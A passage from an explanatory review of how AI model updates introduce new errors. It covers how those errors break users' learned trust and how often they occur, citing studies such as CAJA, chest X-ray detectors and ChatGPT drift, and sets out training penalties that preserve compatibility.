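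It measures consistency by the variance of right and wrong answers, which is p(1 − p) for an accuracy of p. A model that is 80% accurate has a variance of 0.16. Dividing its questions into two halves with accuracies of 100% and 60% lowers the average variance to (0 + 0.24)/2 = 0.12. If both halves have an accuracy of 80%, the variance stays at 0.16, and the division doesn't help predict where the model fails.

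Chen and colleagues built the trees from half of each test and checked the weak groups on the other half. Their results make it possible to calculate error ratios for two models from early 2026:

| | GPT-5.4, overall and weak group | Error ratio in weak group | Claude Opus 4.6, overall and weak group | Error ratio in weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 85% and 80% | 0.26 | 86% and 85% | 0.18 |
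| BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles) | 73% and 41% | 1.46 | 91% and 72% | 0.40 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79% and 70% | 0.42 | 78% and 68% | 0.48 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 90% and 82% | 0.22 | 93% and 77% | 0.30 |

Only one of the eight groups reaches Stringham and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, though six exceed the 0.25 that would matter under CAJA's payoffs. Better models can still have weak spots, but users may have to learn warnings about tasks the AI usually gets right. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people could learn such warnings.

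Some of the more specific contrasts may also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 81.0% of questions about anatomical structure correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 61.9% correctly, but those percentages are consistent with 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21.

Other patterns may be real but invisible to users. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped 1,253 hard questions mainly by which of 18 models failed on them. Of the resulting 25 groups, 87% mixed questions from different tests, such as general knowledge with programming, or science with arithmetic. Saban concludes that a question's record of failures across models is more informative than its text. That record may help a developer predict how another model will do, but users have only the text. The groups were also not sharply separated, and more than half of the results were missing, so Saban filled them in with averages.

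*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts errors by what went wrong in the answer. Its 17 categories, derived from about 7,000 failures by 83 models, include faulty logic, miscalculation and leaving out something the question asked for. A user can't know before asking which of these errors will occur, but could use the categories as a checklist afterwards, since it is often easy to see whether an answer has skipped part of the question.

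Developers can also search for weaknesses beyond a fixed test. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that adapts its questions to find recurring failures, and proposes it for debugging and monitoring. Repeating the search is important because a rule about where a model fails may no longer hold after the model changes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by 0.7 points overall on DROP, but Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was 41 points less accurate on a group of questions involving calculations with large numbers. A user who had correctly learned to trust GPT-5.2 with such calculations would have been wrong to trust GPT-5.4 with them.

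## How can a more accurate model make the team less accurate?

An update can fix many old errors and still add a few on cases that users have stopped checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital readmission classifier that is right 95% of the time. After a year of using it, a doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

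Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, and the old classifier makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients. If she accepts its advice on elderly patients and correctly decides the other cases herself, she makes no mistakes. The new classifier makes only 20 mistakes, but they are all on elderly patients, and she accepts every one.

Developers can easily miss this problem because, as Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* points out, they usually judge an upgrade by the model's performance alone, often its accuracy on standard test data. Accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, regardless of which cases it gets wrong.

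### Locally and globally compatible updates

Software engineers call an update *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to users' beliefs. Let h₁ be the old model, h₂ the updated one, and m(x) the user's mental model, which is true if the user trusts the AI on input x. The update is *locally compatible* with that mental model if

for every x: if m(x) is true and h₁(x) is right, then h₂(x) is right

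This means that the user can go on trusting the AI wherever their trust was justified before. The update is *globally compatible* if

for every x: if h₁(x) is right, then h₂(x) is right

A globally compatible update introduces no new errors, so it is locally compatible with every possible mental model. A developer with many users can't track what each of them believes or give each a different model, so global compatibility is the safer goal.

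An update can be locally compatible for one user and not for another. If the updated classifier makes new errors on patients with diabetes, a doctor who always decides those cases herself is unaffected, but a colleague who trusts the classifier on those patients will accept the errors.

Few updates avoid every new error, so Bansal and colleagues also define a *compatibility score*:

C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

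An update scores 1 if it introduces no new errors, and 0 only if the new model fails on everything the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues mistakenly say that the score is 0 if all the errors are new. In the hospital example above, all 20 of the new classifier's errors are new, yet the score is 930/950, or 97.9%.

The score is therefore hard to interpret without the two models' accuracies. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and they add up to more than 1, the lowest possible score is (a₁ + a₂ − 1) / a₁. For the two hospital classifiers this minimum is also 97.9%, so their score, though high, is the lowest their accuracies allow.

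### What a new error costs

In CAJA, a player gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, so the cost of new errors can be calculated. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 objects in 100 and the player knows exactly which 20 it gets wrong. The player computes those 20, accepts Marvin's answers for the other 80, and earns $3.20.

An update then makes Marvin right about 85 objects, but the player doesn't notice and still overrides exactly the old 20 errors. If *k* of Marvin's 15 remaining errors fall among the 80 objects on which the player trusts it, the player earns

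0.04(80 − k) − 0.16k = 3.20 − 0.20k dollars

Each new error costs 20 cents, because the player loses the 4 cents they used to earn and pays the 16-cent penalty. The compatibility score is (80 − k)/80.

| New errors (k) | Compatibility score | Correct decisions by player and Marvin | Earnings with the old beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | $3.20 |
| 5 | 94% | 95 | $2.20 |
| 12 | 85% | 88 | $0.80 |
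| 15 | 81% | 85 | $0.20 |

If the new model's errors are unrelated to the old model's, it will get 15% of the 80 trusted objects wrong on average. That is 12 new errors, so a result near the bottom of the table doesn't require bad luck.

In the last row, which shows the worst update, a player who knew Marvin's old errors perfectly accepts all 15 of its errors and computes 20 objects that Marvin now gets right. This player earns $3.00 less than before the update. A player who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, up from zero.

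Once a player fully learns the new boundary, they earn $3.40 per 100 objects, only 20 cents more than with the old Marvin, or 0.2 cents more a round. Accepting one wrong answer while learning costs 16 cents, which takes 80 rounds to earn back. The player whose record Bansal and colleagues published made at least five such mistakes while learning one simple rule. The money lost to five mistakes after an update would take 400 rounds to earn back.

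The loss depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were only 4 cents, each new error would cost 8 cents instead of 20, and the player in the last row would still earn $2.00.

The effect of an update also depends on which objects the new errors affect. A player who distrusts everything small, although Marvin originally fails only on small circles, earns $2.40 from the 60 larger objects. If all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fell on small objects that weren't circles, the compatibility score would be 81% again, but this player would still earn $2.40 because they would compute those objects anyway. The compatibility score counts new errors whether or not anyone relied on the answers.

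A large improvement limits the damage, because the new errors can't outnumber the updated model's total errors. If an update took Marvin from 80 right answers to 98, a player with the old beliefs would earn at least $2.80. That minimum is below both the $3.20 from before the update and the $3.92 available to someone who knew the two remaining errors. The player would also take longer to discover the problem, because at an error rate of 2%, three failures take 150 rounds on average.

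### The CAJA update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested whether real players lose money in this way. They had people play CAJA for 150 rounds and updated Marvin at round 75, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The players were in three groups:

- For the *same boundary* group, Marvin's errors followed the old rule, such as "blue and square", but became less frequent.
- For the *compatible* group, the rule gained a condition and became, for example, "small, blue and square". Marvin now got some blue squares right and made no new errors.
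- For the *incompatible* group, the rule also grew from two conditions to three, but it covered objects that Marvin used to get right.

Scores rose as players learned the original rule, then levelled off. The update disrupted scores, which later levelled off again. Players with a compatible update did better than they would have with the old Marvin. Players with an incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin had also become more accurate. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to players having to learn a new boundary.

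The mechanism makes sense, and the fall in scores supports it. A player who accepted every recommendation from Marvin would have earned more after the update, and one who computed every answer would have earned the same. A more accurate Marvin could lower players' earnings only if they were acting on beliefs about where it failed.

The most informative comparison is between the compatible and incompatible groups. After the update, Marvin was equally accurate for both groups and its new rule had three conditions in each, so neither accuracy nor the rule's length explains the difference between them.

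The comparison with the old Marvin is weaker because all three groups received an update. Bansal and colleagues had no fourth group that kept the old Marvin, so they extrapolated the "no update" line. The line therefore depends on an assumption about how players would have done in the second half without an update. They might have kept improving, or become bored and careless. Adding a fourth group would have been an easy way to find out.

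The second half was also short. With errors in 15% of rounds, Marvin makes about 11 mistakes in 75 rounds. The player in the published record saw roughly nine failures before they stopped making most of their wrong decisions, and at the new error rate nine failures would take about 60 rounds. A player who learned at that pace would have had about 15 rounds left to benefit from it.

Even a quick learner could have gained little from the update. Over 75 rounds, perfect knowledge of the new boundary is worth $2.55 and perfect knowledge of the old one $2.40. The 15-cent difference is less than the penalty for accepting a single wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that performance drops while users adjust to an incompatible update, but it provides little evidence about whether they would be better off with the old model in the long run. A longer game or a larger jump in accuracy could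 give a different result.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility* does not mention telling players that Marvin had been updated. If they didn't know, the result applies to silent updates. Players who knew about the update might have tested Marvin again on objects they had stopped checking.

In the other versions of the game, Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players. Doing the same here would tend to remove the players whom the update hurt most, so the measured loss would be too small.

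A new error could do either less or more harm in ordinary work than it did in CAJA. A doctor, unlike a player, may notice that a recommendation for an elderly patient looks odd, which would reduce the harm. But she waits much longer for feedback, so her old beliefs could mislead her for longer than they misled the players.

### What happens when only the explanations change?

An update can change the explanations users see without changing any of the AI's answers. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested this effect by giving people different explanations for the same recommendations. In one experiment, 361 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. For each mushroom, a model gave its prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it, such as cap texture.

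After 15 mushrooms, the researchers told workers that the model had been updated. For some workers, the new model highlighted the same two features as the old one would have. For a second group, it usually replaced one of the two features, and for a third group it usually replaced both. Two more experiments, with 394 and 412 workers, used the same design for a different task, predicting whether borrowers would repay their loans.

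The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often workers' final answers matched the model's. This was true in all three experiments, and among workers who had best understood the original explanations.

In the loan task, where most people have some idea of what should matter, the changes did affect what people thought of the model. When the updated explanations replaced features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, with relevant ones, such as the applicant's credit score, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with workers whose explanations stayed the same. The opposite change lowered it by 0.39. Stated trust rose by 0.27 and fell by 0.20 in the same two cases, but the margins of error for both just include zero. With mushrooms, which few people know much about, trust and satisfaction did not reliably change.

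Workers never learned whether the model's predictions were right, so they had no direct way to tell whether the update had made it more accurate. Among workers who had understood the original explanations, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to believe that accuracy had improved more. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to be an improvement. If so, users may become less watchful just after an update, which is when an incompatible update would do the most harm.

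These results don't contradict the CAJA experiment. All the versions of the new model gave the same answers, so the update gave people no reason to change their decisions. Wang and Yin measured agreement with the model, which can stay the same while accuracy changes. And only 330 of the 1,167 workers correctly answered all three questions about the patterns in the original explanations, so most had no accurate mental model for the update to break.

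### Studies of other model changes

The CAJA experiment appears to be the only one that measures a team's results before and after an update that moves the AI's errors to inputs where users had learned to trust it. One experiment with an artificial task is weak evidence for a general claim about how much harm updates do. Several other studies address parts of the question.

Some updates change how often the AI is right without changing where it errs. Strickland and colleagues made this kind of change without warning in their ship-classification experiments. Pesenti and colleagues announced the change in their face-detection experiment and found no significant carryover from the old AI to the new one. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback while an automated aid's reliability changed from one block of the task to the next.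 Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. Asking users whether they still trust an updated AI may therefore be a poor way to find out whether the update has affected their work.

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) used two real face-recognition models, which Microsoft released in 2017 and 2021. In the study, 252 people used search results from these models to look for other photographs of the people in American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, and the software picked one of the models at random for each search without showing which.

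Participants couldn't tell when the model changed, even though the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one only 20. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had, and in 62% of cases where it hadn't. They did rate the new model as more accurate, at 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They could see that some results were better than others, but couldn't tell whether this was because of a different model or a different photograph.

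| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that the model retrieved | 54% | 76% |
| Retrieved matches that people identified | 56% | 63% |
| People's identifications that were correct | 81% | 81% |
| False matches when no correct one was available | 25% | 28% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model improved team performance only minimally. People found a slightly larger share of the available matches, and the differences in the last two rows are not significant.

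That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The second row counts only matches that appeared in the search results, so it doesn't reflect the new model's success in retrieving more of them. Multiplying the first two rows suggests that people found about 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. The estimate is rough because the two rows don't average over exactly the same searches, but it points to a substantial gain.

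The experiment is weak evidence about outdated mental models, because people switched between the models too often to learn much about either. A small diary study involved people with established habits. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, each investigated ten photographs over two weeks. They knew that the site had added a new model and could switch between it and the old one. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19.

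One user found that the old model ranked a matching face second while the new model left it out, which is a new error in the sense used here. Because the user could still run the old model, the error was easy to spot and did no harm. The users' theories about the models conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching facial features, and another thought the old one took more of them into account. One felt the old model was slower, although both took the same time. The researchers didn't measure how accurate the users' identifications were.

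A better model may also fail to help because it is better at something the team doesn't need. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, an early study by Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, compared two chatbots as partners in a game. One did better on standard tests, but according to Mohanty's (2020) summary, the two did about equally well with human partners.

### When users have to change their own behaviour

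People who use generative AI decide what to ask for as well as what to accept, so an update can make their old instructions less suitable. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this matters. They asked 1,893 people to write prompts that would recreate a target picture as closely as possible. Each person made at least ten attempts, some with the image generator DALL-E 2 and others with its successor, DALL-E 3.

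People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 to measure the effect of the better model alone. This produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3.

The gain in CAJA can be split the same way. For the worst update in the earlier table, earnings fall by $3.00 per 100 objects if the player's beliefs stay fixed. Learning the new boundary then adds $3.20, for a net gain of 20 cents. Users who carried on as before would still have benefited in the picture task, where both parts were positive, but in CAJA they lose nearly all their earnings until they adapt.

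A wrong belief about DALL-E 3 usually leads only to a worse picture, and the user can see the problem at once and try again. New errors are more harmful when users accept an answer without checking it. Each person in the experiment also used only one of the two image generators, so nobody had old habits to unlearn.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while the language model GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's improvement over DALL-E 2. Automatic changes meant to help users can therefore hinder them, even when the underlying model is better.

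Users of medical software may have to change how they read its scores after an update. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested old and new versions of two programs that look for tuberculosis. Each program gives an X-ray an abnormality score, and a clinic sends patients for a laboratory test if their score is above a threshold. The study compared the scores for 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with laboratory results.

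| | AUC | Threshold that catches 90% of tuberculosis cases | Healthy people correctly ruled out at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, version 6 | 0.823 | 62 | 61% |
| CAD4TB, version 7 | 0.903 | 50 | 73% |
| qXR, version 2 | 0.872 | 61 | 67% |
| qXR, version 3 | 0.906 | 60 | 74% |

The CAD4TB and qXR upgrades both separate sick people from healthy ones better. But a clinic that had learned to use a threshold of 62 with CAD4TB, and kept it after upgrading, would miss more cases than before. Version 7 catches 88% of cases at a threshold of 58, so it catches at most 88% at 62. The clinic would also send far fewer healthy people for tests, and staff might notice only that reduction. A clinic using qXR would barely need to adjust, because its threshold moved by one point.

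Qin and colleagues compared the programs' scores without observing any staff, so their results show the effect of keeping an old threshold but not how many clinics would keep one. A clinic couldn't have told from the rise in AUC that CAD4TB needed a new threshold and qXR didn't, because AUC depends only on how a program ranks the X-rays, not on the scores themselves.

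## How often do updates introduce new errors?

Nearly every update that researchers have checked case by case introduced some new errors. This includes updates that raised average accuracy, and even updates that changed nothing except the random numbers in the training process. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure the problem with the negative flip rate, or *new-error rate*:

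new-error rate = cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

An update's gain in accuracy is the share of cases it fixes minus the share it breaks, so the gain alone can't show how many cases it breaks. Suppose a hospital classifier improves from 95% to 98% accuracy and the two versions' errors are independent. The update breaks 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of all cases and fixes 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%, for a net gain of 3 points. Among 1,000 patients, that means 49 corrected predictions and 19 new errors.

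Those 19 errors affect 1.9% of all patients, 2% of the 950 the old classifier got right, and 95% of the 20 the new one gets wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers check how many of a new model's errors are new, as well as its compatibility score. That score can be high even when most of the errors are new.

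### Why retraining changes individual answers

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its average error small. Many different settings of those numbers give about the same average error but produce errors on different cases. The settings training reaches depend on the random starting values, the data and the design of the network. Standard training doesn't account for which cases an older model got right.

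Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of those disagreements were new errors and half were corrections, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the photographs and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

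The table shows results for other image networks and for language models that Xie, Lai and colleagues trained to classify sentences (*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, 2021). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Change | Accuracy | New errors | Old errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | | | |
| ResNet-18, retrained | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 69.8% → 74.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
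| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161, a different design | 69.8% → 77.1% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Twice as many training photographs | 71.4% → 76.4% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500 | 80.7% → 76.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| **Do two questions mean the same?** | | | |
| BERT, retrained | 90.8% → 90.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| BERT to a larger BERT | 90.8% → 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| **Is a sentence grammatical?** | | | |
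| BERT to ALBERT, a different design | 82.8% → 76.5% | 10.7% | 4.4% |

Retraining ResNet-18 introduced more new errors than replacing it with the much more accurate DenseNet-161. On the question task, the larger BERT's new-error rate was about eight times its gain in accuracy. Starting both models from the same trained network doesn't eliminate new errors. When Yan and colleagues did this with two networks trained to identify plants and animals, the new-error rate was 7.8%.

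These rates are still much lower than they would be if errors were independent. For the retrained ResNet-18, independent errors would give a new-error rate of 21%, more than three times the actual rate. Models trained on the same data tend to make errors on the same cases. If the hospital classifier's errors overlapped to a similar degree, its update would introduce errors in about 0.6% of cases instead of 1.9%.

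Updates also introduce new errors in tasks with more complicated outputs. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports new-error rates of at least 1.55%, even after small changes such as a different random seed. In some updates, about three in ten of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

### Classifiers for high-stakes decisions

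Bansal and colleagues tested a much larger change in the amount of training data. They trained classifiers on 200 past cases and then new ones on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay, and a hospital patient will die. They used both logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. The figures are averages over 500 runs.

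| | AUC, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | |
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital mortality | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| **Neural network** | | |
| Reoffending | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital mortality | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the new classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one got right. But the AUC column, as in the chest X-ray comparison, reflects only how well a classifier ranks patients, while the compatibility score also depends on the cut-off that turns a risk score into a yes-or-no prediction. A classifier that gives every patient who will die a risk of 40% and every survivor 10% has a perfect AUC of 1. With a cut-off of 50%, it would miss every death, including any that the old classifier predicted.

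The rise in AUC therefore doesn't show that the new mortality classifier made more correct predictions. With a compatibility score of 0.40, the two classifiers can't both have been more than 62.5% accurate. If the old one was 80% accurate, the new one was at most 52% accurate. The low score may reflect a loss of accuracy at the chosen cut-off, rather than new errors introduced by a more accurate model. Updates to real products may also be less disruptive, because few developers would deploy a classifier trained on only 200 cases.

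Srivastava and colleagues found a much higher compatibility score, 94.5%, when they retrained a credit-risk model on the same data with a different random seed. Each version was right about 70.5% of the time. They also report that 22% of the retrained model's errors were new, but calculating that share from the other two figures gives about 13%.

### When the new data contain mistakes

Developers often add data that nobody has checked carefully, because more data usually improves average accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this with a program that recognises printed and handwritten characters. They trained one version on a small, clean set and another on five times as much data, in which they had mislabelled a quarter of certain look-alike characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o.

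The update raised accuracy from 64% to 77%. Its compatibility score was 89%, meaning that it preserved 89% of the previously correct answers, so it introduced new errors in about 7% of all cases. But accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Zeros, lowercase l's and capital Z's made up nearly half of the new errors, although there were 62 kinds of character and the researchers had not mislabelled any Z's. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a company using the program to catch fake receipts from "Nlke", spelled with a lowercase l, would miss 86% of them after the update, up from 55% before.

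Checking accuracy in each category would reveal the problem with zeros, but it can miss new errors in a group that spans several categories. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the labels on some reviews of comedy films before training a model to tell positive reviews from negative. At some levels of mislabelling, the update made the model more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on reviews of comedies.

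### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Users of a chat service may not know when the provider has changed the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

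Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, and cheaper adjustments afterwards affect which of those abilities it uses for a given request.

They also found that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that accuracy appeared to collapse because the study had tested only primes.

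The figures of 84% and 51% come from Chen and colleagues' revised version, in which half the numbers are composite, so testing only primes can't explain the drop. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About four in five random composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could probably spot many of these even if it guessed on the harder ones.

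The revised results still support the distinction between behaviour and capability. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its steps, but the June version usually answered in a single word. Without the request for steps, the March version was right only 60% of the time and the June version 51%, so most of the drop came from the missing steps. When writing programs, the June version added formatting marks around the code. After they removed the extra text, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version.

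How an AI system behaves matters more to a user's mental model than what it is able to do. A person who has learned to trust GPT-4's answers to a certain kind of request will accept new errors whether the model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the effect on users can be very similar. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a different prompt might restore the old behaviour only if the model still has the ability.

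A less dramatic result from the same study may be more typical. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The new-error rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.2%, depending on how many of the changed answers were wrong both times. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

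### New errors in more recent models

Recent studies that compare models answer by answer have found new errors too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade search results for relevance from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as right if it matched a human's exactly.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched more human grades than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that 3.1 had got right. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, this new-error rate was 4.8% with a fairly simple prompt and 11.5% with one that had the model grade each result against a list of questions. Meta's older Llama models had a similar rate of 6.7% between versions 3 and 3.1, but Llama 3 had been right on only about 23% of cases, so the update lost more than a quarter of its right answers. Some of these errors are minor, since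 giving a 2 where a person gave a 3 counts as wrong.

When average accuracy falls after an update, the rate of new errors is at least as large as the fall. With the simpler prompt, accuracy on one set of searches fell from 56% with GPT-4o mini to 36% with GPT-5 mini, so at least 20% of cases were new errors. With the other prompt, accuracy rose from 39% to 45%. The same update could therefore help or hurt users depending on how they had learned to phrase the task.

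Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small models that anyone can download. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. Each update therefore lost at least 8% of the old model's solutions. Some of the new errors fell outside the cases where the old model had been least confident, so a user who double-checked only those cases would miss them.

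For the most capable models, published evidence consists mainly of scores on particular tasks:

- In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), which tested models on designing computer hardware, GPT-5 scored 50.5, against 68.0 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5.
- In *ContractBench* (2026), GPT-4o passed 80% of attempts at a task that required waiting when a service limited the number of requests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never passed, because they kept retrying until they had used up their allowance.
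- *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-5 became much worse at holding back unwanted advice, though its average score hid this. An earlier draft had reported a decline for Claude Opus 4.7 as well, but that result came from only four shared scenarios. With properly matched data, Opus 4.7 had improved.

These failures were selected, so they can't show how often updates cause such drops. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted changed answers more systematically and found that the later stages of training usually caused low to moderate losses, alongside moderate to large gains in maths and logic. *ProbeLLM*'s search for weaknesses found 16 groups of related failures in GPT-3.5 but only 5 in GPT-5.2, and a model that makes fewer errors in total has less room for new ones.

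Randomness can also make an update look worse than it is. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, two runs of the same model will show a new-error rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the model always choose its most likely next word, as Sheng and Lu did, or by asking each question several times.

### Which new errors would a user notice?

Users are most likely to notice new errors that have an obvious symptom or affect a recognisable kind of input. Someone who pasted GPT-4's code straight into a program would have found the extra formatting marks at once. An employee who checked the character-recognition program's output would soon see that it misread nearly every zero.

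Some errors in language tasks also cluster this way. Xie and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs built around a single feature of grammar or vocabulary. In one test of switching between active and passive sentences, the old model made almost no mistakes, while a larger replacement failed on 90% of the pairs. A user who worked with such sentences could learn to distrust the new model on them, but only after seeing it fail.

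People may also notice a scattered error if they see the same input again. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the owner of a photo collection will see that the new version of the sorting software has mislabelled a picture the old one got right. But someone who screens loan applications rarely sees the same case twice. When a retrained BERT breaks 2.3% of cases and fixes 2.1%, a user like this sees about as many errors as before and is unlikely to discover that they are now in different cases.

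Unannounced changes make this harder because users don't know when to check for new errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a set of complicated eligibility rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name, with no announced version change. Users would have had no more warning if accuracy had fallen.

Even a fairly high new-error rate can be hard to detect in ordinary use. If an update introduces errors in 1.9% of cases, someone who asks 20 questions a day and checks one answer in ten will find a new error about every 26 days. They won't know whether the old model would have made the same mistake.

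## How can an update be trained to avoid new errors?

Users are unlikely to catch scattered new errors, so developers have tried to prevent them during training. Most of the proposed methods do this by taking the old model's answers into account.

### Penalising new errors

Training adjusts a model to make its *loss*, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, as small as possible. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only where the old model was right:

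L_c = L + λ × D

D = L if the old model was right about the case, and 0 if it was wrong

D is called the *dissonance*, and λ sets its weight. The total is L + λL, or (1 + λ)L, on a case the old model got right, and L on any other case. The method therefore gives those cases 1 + λ times the normal weight.

Suppose 100 patients in the new training data have identical records, and 45 of them came back to hospital. The old classifier was trained on few such patients and predicts that all of them will come back, so it is right about 45. After ordinary training, the new classifier estimates that each patient has a 45% chance of coming back, so it predicts that none will. That fixes 55 errors and introduces 45. With λ = 0.5, the 45 patients the old classifier got right count as 67.5, and the estimate rises to 67.5/122.5, or 55%. The new classifier then makes the same predictions as the old one,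 so it introduces no new errors, but it gets 10 fewer patients right than it would with ordinary training. Its estimated probability is also 10 points too high, which would mislead a doctor who relied on it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried two versions in which the new model copies the old model's probabilities. *Imitation* dissonance penalises any departure from them, and *strict imitation* does so only where the old model was right. Both performed worse than the original version because the old model's probabilities were less accurate.

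For example, suppose a patient came back, but the old classifier had put the chance of that at only 30%. With imitation, the new estimate that minimizes the loss for this patient is (1 + 0.3λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, that is 44%, so the new classifier repeats the mistake. Strict imitation would not apply to this patient, because the old classifier was wrong. But if the old classifier had correctly predicted the return with an estimate of 55%, strict imitation would pull the new estimate to 64%, however clear the new evidence was, whereas the original version would push it towards 100%.

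### How much accuracy does compatibility cost?

Bansal and colleagues gradually raised λ for their classifiers of reoffending, credit risk and hospital mortality. At first, the compatibility score rose with little loss of performance. In the second half of the curves, each further gain in compatibility reduced performance much more. They conclude that a developer can choose an update that is at least somewhat more compatible without a significant loss of performance.

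Compatibility may reduce performance more than the flat part of the curves suggests, because Bansal and colleagues measured performance by AUC. Giving extra weight to cases the old model got right can push many predictions across the cut-off without changing how the classifier ranks the cases. That could raise or lower the number of correct answers while leaving the AUC the same.

Whether a loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how long users take to adjust. Suppose that in CAJA, Marvin's developer can choose between two updates. The old Marvin was right about 80 objects in 100, and the player knew exactly which ones it got right.

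| | Right answers | New errors | Earnings with the old beliefs | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate update | 85 | 12 | $0.80 | $3.40 |
| More compatible update | 83 | 2 | $2.80 | $3.32 |

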